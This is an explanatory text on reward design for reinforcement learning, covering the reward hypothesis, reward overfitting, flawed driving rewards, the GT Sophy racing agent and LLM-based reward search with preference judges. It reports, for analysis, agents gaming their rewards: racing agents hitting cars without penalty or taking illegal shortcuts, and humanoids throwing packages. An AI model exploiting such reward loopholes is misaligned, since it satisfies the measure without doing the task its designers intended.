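Even with unlimited computing power, some fitness functions can't be written as a sum of step rewards. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* claims that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which goals fit this claim.

They describe a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. A policy acting in an environment produces one such distribution, so the goal also ranks policies. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

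1. The ranking covers every pair of distributions, though it may call them equally good.
2. It contains no cycles.
3. Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which one ranks higher.
4. If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility u, one number for each history, whose average reproduces the ranking. One can always turn u into a reward for each step by taking the change in u that the step causes, but this change may depend on everything that happened before the step.

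A fifth condition removes the dependence on the past. Take two possible futures and put the same step t in front of both. The strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but the preference can't reverse. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when the utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h. This is the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

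The earlier fitness function for the gripper, the share of test attempts that end with the cube held up, meets the conditions because it is an average over attempts and a reward of 1 at the end of each success expresses it. Other reasonable goals break the conditions, such as putting two cubes into different boxes in either order. Whether the second cube should go in the left box depends on where the first one went, so a reward that depends only on the current step can't express the goal. Adding the first choice to the state solves this.

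A limit on an average is harder to deal with. Suppose the designer wants as many lifts as possible with an average force of at most 10 newtons. Fast lifting scores 3 but averages 15 newtons, which breaks the limit, so it ranks below slow lifting, which scores 1 and averages 10. If the robot stands idle half the time in both cases, the average forces fall to 7.5 and 5. Both are now allowed, and fast lifting ranks higher, with a score of 1.5 against 0.5. This reversal violates the third condition. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that goals of this kind can also violate the fourth.

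A fitness function for policies can also depend on what a policy would do in situations that never arise. For example, a designer may want a gripper that would let go if someone's hand came near, but no hand ever appears in the simulator. Two policies that differ only in whether they would let go then produce identical histories, so no reward computed from those histories can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that policies with the same histories are equally good. To train the gripper to let go, the designer would have to add hands to the simulator.

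The theorem also covers rewards based on what the designer observes, which can be more than the agent observes, so reward code may use exact positions that the policy doesn't receive as input. Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward from a suitable ranking, but a designer whose fitness function is hidden can't supply that ranking. The designer may not even have a complete ranking, for instance if "Lift the cube gently" leaves open whether a quick lift that makes a tiny dent is better than a slow lift that makes none.

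### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can express the goal perfectly and still produce a bad policy. The outer loop scores a reward R by F(A(R)), the fitness of the policy that the learner A produces from R, so a low score can come from either the reward or the learner. Treating the score as a property of the reward alone assumes that A returns a good policy for any reward.

The benchmark study used PPO at its library's default settings on two of its four groups of tasks, a setup the paper describes as "deliberately modest". The stated reason is that a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards.

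Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether the ranking of rewards changes as well. They call a reward *overfitted* if it beats another reward with the algorithms and settings used to choose it, but loses to that other reward over a wider range of algorithms and settings. They used a version of the hunger-and-thirst world with 200-step episodes. They gave each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst one of nine values, discarded rewards that obviously favoured drinking forever, and kept 5,196. Under each reward, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger over all of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again.

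To compare whole algorithms they used 107 rewards written by human experts, since training deep networks on thousands of rewards would have taken too long. A2C and DDQN are two other standard deep-learning methods. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

| Change of learner | Rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
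| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that two rewards picked at random keep their order about 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some individual differences were large. One reward gave −1 in every condition except "neither hungry nor thirsty", where it gave 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs with this reward, the agent averaged roughly 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, and roughly 13,000 at 0.99.

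The low correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. When many rewards perform about equally well, noise across only ten runs will change their ranking. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a given reward, so part of the effect is unrelated to how well the agent learns. Because the score covers all of training, it also favours rewards that agents learn from quickly, while a designer may care only about the final policy. But noise can't explain a sevenfold difference that held up over 1,000 runs.

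Booth and colleagues also found an exception, a task where a sparse reward worked well. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task's own measure, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. An agent wandering a small grid will eventually find food by accident, whereas a robot arm is unlikely to plug in a charger that way.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, do the same job by hand. Each had an hour to choose four reward values, an algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. Participants tried an average of about four reward functions each. All but one departed from the sparse reward, although every available algorithm could learn from it.

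For 16 of the 30 participants, the final reward was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. The researchers checked this with value iteration, which calculates the best policy for a reward almost exactly, so even a perfect learner would have learned the wrong behaviour from these rewards. Most of them worked when food and water were close together (25 of the 30 participants had a valid reward for that case) but failed when food and water were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only easy layouts would not have noticed.

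The cause was usually that people scored each condition by how good it seemed. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1.0 |

This reward ranks the conditions plausibly, but the best policy under it is to drink forever. The learner adds up rewards over time, so an agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 repeatedly without making the long trip to the food. Of the 30 participants, 83% reasoned about how good each condition was, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

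Participants overfit here as well. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The 68% is a rough figure, because each participant's final choice went through around nine comparisons, and a deficit of 20,000 steps out of a million in any of them counted as overfitting.

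All of this comes from one small grid world, and Booth and colleagues say that other domains need the same study. Their method also relies on a measure of success that everyone accepts and a computer can calculate. They note that such a measure is hard to specify in many settings, and that their method would not readily apply there.

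## Why the fitness function may be unavailable during training

Booth and colleagues measured success by the number of steps an agent spent without hunger, which a program can count, so they could show that experts had chosen poor rewards. Many goals have no measure that a program can compute. In their work on Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can consult the fitness function during the search for a reward, because success may be too vague to define, too complex to put into numbers or too expensive to assess. Success may also depend on facts missing from the record of what the agent did.

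### Vague, complex, expensive or unrecorded

Sportsmanship in motor racing is a vague standard. GT Sophy is Sony AI's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo. The game doesn't fully enforce racing etiquette, so a judge called a steward watches the race and hands out penalties, as Sony AI's *Peeking Under the Hood of GT Sophy* explains. The company's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes its engineers' attempts to turn the stewards' judgement into code.

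Early racing agents lost reward for every collision, including those their opponents caused, and were sometimes too timid. With a very large penalty, an agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. The engineers next tried to penalise only the collisions their agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, based partly on conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agents found ways to hit other cars without a penalty. Shortly before a match in July 2021, test drivers told the engineers that the agents would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship. The engineers went back to a small penalty for any contact and added larger ones for clearer offences, such as running into a car from behind. In the match, the agents received two collision infractions and a warning, and the human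 drivers received one infraction. The new reward was good enough for racing, but stewards still judged whether the driving was sporting.

Judges can also disagree about a vague standard. When people who knew Gran Turismo compared pairs of agents, they agreed about 79% of the time. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot completed the task, but only 0.54 on whether it did so naturally. Two raters is a very small sample, but the gap suggests that people may use different fitness functions to judge what is natural.

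A backflip, another of Ma and colleagues' examples, is easy to recognise but complex to encode. A programmer might require a full backward rotation in the air and a landing on both feet, but a humanoid could meet both conditions with its arms flailing and fall over a second later. The programmer would then have to add conditions for balance, arm movement and posture, each with its own threshold.

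Expert judgement can be a good fitness function but cost too much to use on every candidate. Human experts typically judge the versions of GT Sophy meant for production. For their experiments, Ma and colleagues replaced the experts with statistics on time in contact with other cars and time off the track. They added the second statistic because some agents were taking illegal shortcuts.

The fitness function may depend on facts missing from the record. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a passenger on the way to a drug store whom the car drops off too early. How much this matters depends on whether the passenger needs urgent medicine or a snack, which the car probably doesn't know. A driver who brakes late but safely can also frighten a passenger, and a log of speeds and positions doesn't record fear. Video also leaves out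 some facts, such as contact force.

### Evidence from self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues studied how researchers had written rewards for driving. They collected 19 publications, including every paper they could find on the subject from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten of these in detail, usually by corresponding with the people who wrote them, and looked for eight kinds of flaw. Some checks were possible for only some of the papers:

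| Finding | Publications |
|---|---|
| The reward includes hints about how to drive | 13 of 19 |
| Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| The reward demands safer driving than a drunk teenager's | 0 of 9 |
| The designers used trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| The paper fully describes the learning problem | 1 of 10 |

The hints reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, but they can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

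For the second row, Knox and colleagues calculated the total reward for two cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. They assume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashed car a higher total.

The third row is about risk. Under the seven rewards that favour the crashed car, driving scores higher than staying parked however often the car crashes. Each of the other two implies a crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. Suppose arriving earns 100 points and staying parked earns 0. If a crash loses 100 points, the two options balance when the car crashes on every second trip. If a crash loses about a million points, they balance at one crash in 10,000 trips. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, they balance at about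 2,000 times a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Designers can't simply raise the penalty, because an agent that still drives badly may then learn not to move at all, like the racing agent that pulled over. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves, but changing the reward during training makes learning harder for methods such as PPO.

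They also tried to write down three parts of a fitness function for driving themselves, and each caused trouble:

- **Progress.** The obvious measure is the share of the route covered. By this measure, a car that always stops halfway does as well on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.
- **Obeying the law.** Penalties come as fines, lost time and possibly prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another.
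- **Passenger experience.** Surveys are biased and may be too disruptive to run after every trip, and it isn't clear what they should measure.

Even with good measures of all three, a designer would still have to combine them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, and they are fairly optimistic about this because governments already price some of the hardest items. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

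The survey shows that capable researchers published rewards that contradict judgements almost everyone shares. It doesn't show that a good fitness function for driving is impossible, and driving may be harder than most tasks because it affects so many people. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards other than these manual checks, and considered at least one of them impractical to do by hand in such a complex domain. Still, the checks let designers who can't write a formula for good driving use what they do know, such as that a parked car is better than a crashed one.

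### When the metric is as hard to write as the reward

If F is missing, the designer could try to write one. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because someone who could design a good fitness measure could arguably design a good reward just as easily. Ma and colleagues make the weaker claim that a fitness metric is not necessarily simpler to design than a reward.

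The fitness function F can be easier to write than the reward R, because F only has to rank finished policies, whereas R also has to guide an untrained agent towards success. For example, checking whether a charger is within 5 millimetres of its target takes one line of code, but robot arms trained with that check as their reward learned very little. When the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as success or in measuring it, both F and R are hard to write.

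Hazra and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks in which they consider good behaviour hard to quantify: driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. They still wrote a fitness formula for each task to use in comparisons. The driving formula scores speed and distance from the planned path and penalises collisions, but it has no term for smoothness, although the written goal includes smooth driving.

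In a test with heavier traffic, a human driver scored 0.75 on this formula and completed all 1,000 steps. An agent trained on the best reward from the search scored 0.68, although its episodes ended after 135 steps on average. Collisions and speeding both end an episode early. Because the formula gave these two drivers similar scores, it is a poor guide to who drives well.

### What a written goal leaves open

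A written goal usually names a result and gives little detail about how to achieve it. Lee and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that has to deliver a package. Kicking or throwing the package to the target counts as success, and humanoids trained on some rewards did this. Lee and colleagues' instruction also tells the humanoid to walk to the package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push. The instruction still doesn't specify how hard to push, or whether a slow delivery is better than one that scuffs the box.

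Sometimes one word of the goal contains most of the detail. In a trot, a four-legged animal moves diagonally opposite legs together. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, point out that a robot told to trot forward could pull itself along with its front legs while dragging its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for forward motion. Someone who knows what a trot looks like would reject this immediately, and Sadikoglu and colleagues say that such qualities are often easier to recognise by eye than to specify. To grade their experiments, they wrote a formula for trotting that multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping to the right speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. A trot can therefore be measured, but only after somebody has decided that these four things matter and how to score each one.

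The designer may not know in advance everything they want from the agent. Ma and colleagues note that when the fitness function F exists only in the user's mind, the written goal is often imperfect, and users refine their idea of a good agent only by watching agents. For example, someone who asks for a fast lap may discover on seeing one that they also object to cutting corners. Knox and colleagues generally criticise adjusting a reward after watching what the agent learns. But they accept it when watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of what the task should measure, provided the change to the reward reflects only this new understanding.

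If a search relies on the designer's verdicts and the designer's standard changes in the third round, the scores from the first two rounds measure something slightly different from the later ones. The search may have already discarded a reward that the designer would now prefer.

### What it would cost to ask a person

A person can act as F by watching the agents, but can't practically supply the reward for every training episode. The search considered earlier, with 40 training runs of a million steps each, produces 80,000 episodes of 500 steps. If rating one episode takes a minute, rating all of them would take about 1,333 hours, or 33 working weeks of 40 hours.

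Judging only the finished policies takes much less time. One episode from each of the 40 policies takes 40 minutes to judge. Ten episodes from each take under seven hours and are fairer to a policy that has an unlucky start.

Comparing policies in pairs takes somewhat more time. If the 40 policies come in five rounds of eight, each round has 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, which makes 140 comparisons. With two one-minute clips per comparison, that is 4 hours and 40 minutes. A vague goal may well require a second judge, which doubles the time. The judges also have to be available after every round, because the next rewards depend on their verdicts.

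### Three degrees of access

These costs suggest three situations for a designer:

- **F is free to query.** Eureka and most of the methods that came after it compute a success score for every candidate. The benchmark study calls this supervised search.
- **F is available at a price.** A person or an expert panel can judge some policies, but the search has to ration their time.
- **F is never queried.** The search uses something else to choose among rewards, such as a vision-language model that watches the agents. The benchmark study calls a search unsupervised if it never sees the benchmark's score.

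Real systems don't always fit just one of these situations. Ma and colleagues assume that F is inaccessible, but in their main system a person comments on the best agent of each round. Researchers who study the third situation usually have a benchmark score, which they hide from the search and use to grade the result. A designer whose fitness function is truly hidden has no such score and needs human judges even for the final grade.

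REvolve is a detailed example of paying for F. GPT-4 writes and revises reward programs, as in Eureka, but people decide which ones are good. Each round, or generation, works like this:

1. GPT-4 produces 16 new rewards. It either changes one component of an existing reward or combines components from two. The search keeps its rewards in 13 separate groups, with occasional exchanges between them, so that one early success doesn't take over.
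2. The system trains a policy on each reward.
3. Evaluators watch pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were satisfactory or needed improvement.
4. The system converts the choices into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players, and the ticked boxes into sentences for GPT-4.
5. A new reward survives if its rating is at least the average of its group.

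Every policy starts with a rating σ of 1500. When policy A meets policy B, the ratings imply an expected result for A, and the rating then moves towards the actual result f, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}, \qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A)$$

If two policies are both rated 1500, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. A policy rated 1600 gains only about 8 points for beating one rated 1400, but the weaker policy would gain about 24 for winning. Hazra and colleagues chose comparisons over scores partly because raters would otherwise have to readjust their scales as the agents improved. Comparisons help when a rater becomes stricter overall, but not when the rater starts caring about something new.

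In each of the seven generations of a full search, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs of clips each, making 1,400 judgements in total. At 35 seconds a clip, watching both clips of every pair in turn takes about 27 hours. Training the driving agents took much longer, at about 50 hours per generation on 16 GPUs, or 350 hours overall.

To test the results, new evaluators compared the best policies from each method. Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve and Eureka with the hand-written fitness formulas and automatic feedback in place of people. These are the final Elo ratings:

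| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human judgement | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, written formula | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human judgement | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, written formula | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human judgement gave better results than the formula in all six comparisons. The advantage was real but moderate, with gaps of 46 to 123 points, which, taken at face value, means winning about 57% to 67% of direct comparisons. Surprisingly, the searches guided by people also scored higher on the written formulas than the searches that had optimised those formulas. For the humanoid and the robot hand, Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback was too sparse, while people's comments gave GPT-4 more information.

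The experiment changed the scores and the comments together, so it can't show which of them helped. Hazra and colleagues ran only two random seeds because of the computation required. The driving goal they gave GPT-4 included a target speed range and a request to stay near the centre of the road, so the experiment didn't test a goal that exists only in someone's head.

### Three ways to write the hidden case

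When F is never queried, researchers still have to define what the search is looking for. Three groups do so differently:

| Work | Hidden or judged quantity | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Fitness F(π) of a policy π | Find R that maximises F(A(R)) |
| Lee and colleagues | Score S(π, I) of a policy against an instruction I | Find R that maximises S(L(E, R), I) |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues | Discrepancy d_H(τ, T) between a rollout τ and the behaviour a person intends by task T | Find r with a small average discrepancy |

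Ma and colleagues keep the original reward design formula and add only the condition that the search cannot use F. In Lee and colleagues' formula, L is the learning algorithm and E the environment. Sadikoglu and colleagues call their average the behavioural gap:

$$\Delta_H(r; T) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_r}\big[d_H(\tau, T)\big]$$

Here π_r is the policy trained on reward r, and d_H is zero or more. They describe d_H as an implicit human criterion that the search does not evaluate directly, and they look for a small gap, rather than the smallest possible one, within a fixed budget of experiments.

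The role of the written goal differs between these definitions. The two designers from earlier both write "Lift the cube gently", but one worries about dents and the other about noise. Ma and colleagues' formula allows a different best reward for each designer, and so does Sadikoglu and colleagues' formula, since d_H depends on what the person intended. With a single fixed score S, Lee and colleagues' formula gives both designers the same set of best rewards, but rewording the instruction can change that set.

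Sadikoglu and colleagues average over rollouts, which also limits what they can express. A robot that trots perfectly half the time and falls over the other half may have the same average discrepancy as one that always trots passably. A fitness function that scores whole policies can rank the reliable robot higher.

The definitions also differ in how they treat a judge's mistakes. Both Lee and colleagues and Sadikoglu and colleagues use a vision-language model to assess videos during the search. If S is defined as that model's rating, a reward that produces convincing but wrong behaviour counts as a good solution. With a separate F or d_H, the same reward counts as a failure, even though the search cannot detect it.

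## Ranking trained policies by pairwise comparison

A search that can't compute the fitness function still has to choose among the policies it trains. Ma and colleagues built a system for Gran Turismo 7 that compares agents two at a time. A judge looks at recordings of both and picks the one that better meets the written goal. The most successful agent supplies the reward for the next round. A person also comments on that agent, and the comments seem to have mattered more than the comparisons.

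### One round of the search

The goal is one sentence, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Ma and colleagues chose vague wording on purpose, to keep their own ideas about good racing out of it. A round then has six steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, writes ten reward functions. It first describes the components of each reward in plain English, then turns the description into code and gives every component a weight. If the code crashes on random states and actions, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again.
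2. The system checks how well each of the ten rewards fits the verdicts from earlier rounds and keeps the best five.
3. It trains a policy on each of the five for 1.8 million training steps, using a version of soft actor-critic.
4. The judge compares the five agents in every possible pair, which takes ten comparisons. The system stores the verdicts.
5. A statistical model converts the ten verdicts into a score for each agent, and the agent with the highest score wins the round.
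6. A person watches the winner and writes a comment. GPT-4o receives this comment along with the winner's reward code and the values of its components during training. It can then change a weight, rewrite a component, remove one or add one.

The search returns the reward that wins the fourth round, and Ma and colleagues then train new policies on it for five times as long as during the search. The judge therefore compares agents that have probably not finished learning. It also never compares an agent with the winner of an earlier round, so the fourth winner may be worse than the third without anyone noticing.

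The judge consists of two models in sequence. A recording of four laps lasts 10 to 30 minutes, so the system uses only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, and cuts it into 15-second clips. The judge will therefore miss a collision on the last lap. GPT-4.1, which can interpret images, receives one clip from each agent, with the game's data for every frame, and describes and compares the driving. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must name one agent as better, without declaring a tie. Ma and colleagues found it important to show GPT-4.1 both clips at once, because a flawed description does little harm as long as it is right about which agent drove better.

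Scoring each agent separately against the written goal would take five assessments per round instead of ten, but Ma and colleagues consider comparisons more robust.

### From verdicts to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each policy i a score b_i. It assumes that the probability of i beating j depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i} + e^{b_j}}$$

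Elo uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, but on a different scale. Elo adjusts two policies' ratings after every comparison, so the final ratings can depend on the order of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit instead finds the scores that make the full set of verdicts most probable.

Suppose a judge compares policies A and B 15 times and A wins 10. The odds are 2 to 1, so A's score should be ln 2, or about 0.69, above B's. If B also beats C in 10 of 15 comparisons, B's score should be 0.69 above C's. Setting C's score to 0 gives these results:

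| Policy | Score | Predicted wins against C, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 12 |
| B | 0.69 | 10 |
| C | 0 | – |

The model predicts that A beats C with odds of 4 to 1, even if nobody has compared them. If A then wins 12 of 15 actual comparisons with C, the three scores fit all the results exactly. If A wins only 8, no set of scores fits all the results exactly, and the best-fitting scores for A and C are closer together.

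In the Gran Turismo system, the judge compares each pair once per round. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the agents in the same order as their number of wins, so the system could have counted wins instead. (An agent that beats all four others has no finite best-fitting score, since raising its score always makes its wins more probable, but it still ranks first.) The model would be more useful if some pairs were missing or the judge repeated some comparisons.

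With one verdict per pair, a single mistake can change the winner. Agents can also tie for first place. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat the other two agents, each of the three has three wins. No set of scores can represent a cycle like this, and the system has to choose one of the three arbitrarily.

### Agreement with human experts

To test the judge, Ma and colleagues took ten rounds at random from their searches, with ten pairs of agents in each. Ten people who knew the game watched videos of 20 to 30 pairs each and chose the better agent according to the same written goal. At least two people judged every pair. The table shows how often different judges agreed with these people:

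| Judge | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Video | 78.5% |
| Models | Video and game data | 74.1% |
| Models | Game data only | 71.5% |
| Models | Video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. With both kinds of evidence, the judge's advantage over guessing was about 85% as large as people's. With video alone, it was less than half as large. People did better from video, so the useful information was in the pictures, but GPT-4.1 often failed to extract it. The good result depends on a simulator that records the relevant facts as numbers, though later vision models may rely less on those numbers.

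The human rate isn't strictly an upper limit for the judge, although Ma and colleagues treat it as one. If every pair had a right answer and each person independently gave it 88% of the time, two people would agree about 79% of the time, while a judge that was always right would agree with each of them 88% of the time. The gap between the actual judge and a perfect one may therefore be larger than the four points in the table.

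### Screening rewards before training

Training is by far the slowest step. A production version of GT Sophy takes about ten days to train on an A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The shorter runs in the search use a fifth as many training steps, which suggests about two days each. Dropping five of the ten rewards before training would save about ten machine-days per round, but this is only useful if the system drops the right ones.

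The system chooses with the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which tests a new reward on old recordings. Each stored verdict refers to recordings of two agents. The system runs the new reward code on both recordings, calculates the average reward per step, and checks whether the agent that the judge preferred gets the higher average. With P agreements among D stored preferences, the coefficient is

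$$\sigma = \frac{2P - D}{D}$$

Computing the coefficient requires no training. If the reward agrees with 15 of 20 preferences, the coefficient is (30 − 20)/20 = 0.5. A coefficient of 1 means full agreement, 0 is what a random reward would get on average, and −1 means the reward disagrees with every preference.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the coefficient to help engineers who design rewards for an expert in another field. The expert ranks examples of behaviour, and the engineer checks whether a proposed reward puts them in the same order. The paper's version, based on Kendall's τ, allows for ties and reduces to the formula above when there are none.

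In their self-driving car example, a proposed reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so this reward ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six possible comparisons, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

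The coefficient in this original form has a useful mathematical property. One common kind of shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every step, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an endless history, the discounted sum of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every term except the first cancels. Histories that begin in the same state all shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change and neither does the coefficient. An engineer can add hints of this kind to help the agent learn without affecting the score. The guarantee doesn't strictly carry over to the Gran Turismo version, which averages rewards over finite recordings of different lengths.

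Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient by asking 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning to choose the better of two rewards for the hunger-and-thirst world. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the reward values alone and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The size of this difference is very uncertain because the groups were small and results varied widely between people.

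### Too few preferences to screen with

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the coefficient predicts which trained agents the judge will prefer. They pooled the 400 preferences from ten searches, drew random samples of various sizes, and calculated the rewards' coefficients from each sample. For every pair of trained agents, they checked whether the judge had preferred the one whose reward had the higher coefficient.

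The predictions clearly beat chance only after about 100 preferences, but each search collected 40. The screening could use at most 30 of them, because the last ten arrived after the final screening. It had none in the first round, 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 30 in the fourth. Ma and colleagues conclude that the screening was unlikely to have helped much, so the system was probably choosing five of its ten rewards more or less at random.

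The figure of 100 may also be too low for practical use. As described, the test checks predictions against all 400 preferences, including the ones in the sample, which makes large samples look better than they would on new preferences. It also measures agreement with the judge even where the judge is wrong.

Much less data seemed to be enough in the hunger-and-thirst world, where Muslimani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between coefficients from 12 recordings and coefficients from 1,200. With 25 recordings, the correlation rose to 0.93. But a full ranking of 12 recordings contains 66 comparisons. The recordings also ranged from very bad to good, and the ranking had no errors because it came from a count of steps without hunger. The researchers also tested something easier, whether a small sample gives the same coefficient as a large one, which can be true even if neither coefficient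 predicts what an agent will learn.

Even with plenty of data, a high coefficient doesn't guarantee a good agent, because a reward can rank old recordings correctly and still train a bad one. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else ranks every success above every failure, but most robot arms trained on such a reward learned little. Ma and colleagues took the final rewards of two unsuccessful searches and adjusted the weights until both rewards correlated almost perfectly, over a set of recorded races, with the reward of the best search. One of the retrained agents improved, while the other finished in better positions but collided more than they had expected from the correlation.

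One remedy for the shortage is to collect the preferences in advance. Muslimani and colleagues did this for Gran Turismo 7 and used the preferences to learn reward weights directly. The usual way to learn a reward from preferences is to put its total reward for each recording in place of the Bradley-Terry scores and adjust the weights to make the verdicts probable. They instead maximised a smooth version of the coefficient,

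$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two recordings, y is 1 if the first is better and −1 if the second is, and α controls how sharply the formula separates similar returns. The tanh function levels off, so a comparison that the reward gets badly wrong stops influencing the weights. With the Bradley-Terry method its influence stays large and can cancel out that of correct comparisons.

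With 1,429 comparisons of lap times, the paper's method raised the weight on progress from the default 1.0 to 7.0, and the average lap time fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. The Bradley-Terry method lowered the weight to 0.5 and produced slower laps than the default. With 118 comparisons for each style, the paper's method also produced recognisably aggressive and timid drivers. In each case the reward's components already existed, and the method set only one or two weights. The labels came from lap times and measurable signs of aggression, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when good driving is hard to measure.

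### Screening by success and failure

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system for robot tasks with a simpler test that needs no judge. When a set of recordings includes both successful and failed attempts, the successes can be treated as preferred to the failures. A sensible reward function should therefore give every success a higher average reward per step than any failure. CARD accepts a reward function if this holds for more than 80% of its checks. Otherwise, it skips training and sends the language model two recordings with an explanation of the problem.

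CARD's test uses the average reward per step because episodes often end as soon as the robot succeeds, so failures run longer and can accumulate more reward. But the learner maximises the sum. Suppose a gripper lifts the cube in 50 steps with an average reward of 0.8, and in another attempt hovers for all 200 steps with an average of 0.5. The reward passes CARD's test, but the total is 40 for lifting and 100 for hovering. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 32 and 43, so hovering still earns more, which is reward flooding that the per-step average hides.

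Sun and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 robot tasks. When they removed the explanations that follow a failed test, performance dropped on the three tasks they tried. But each search revises the reward only twice, so the test can save at most two training runs.

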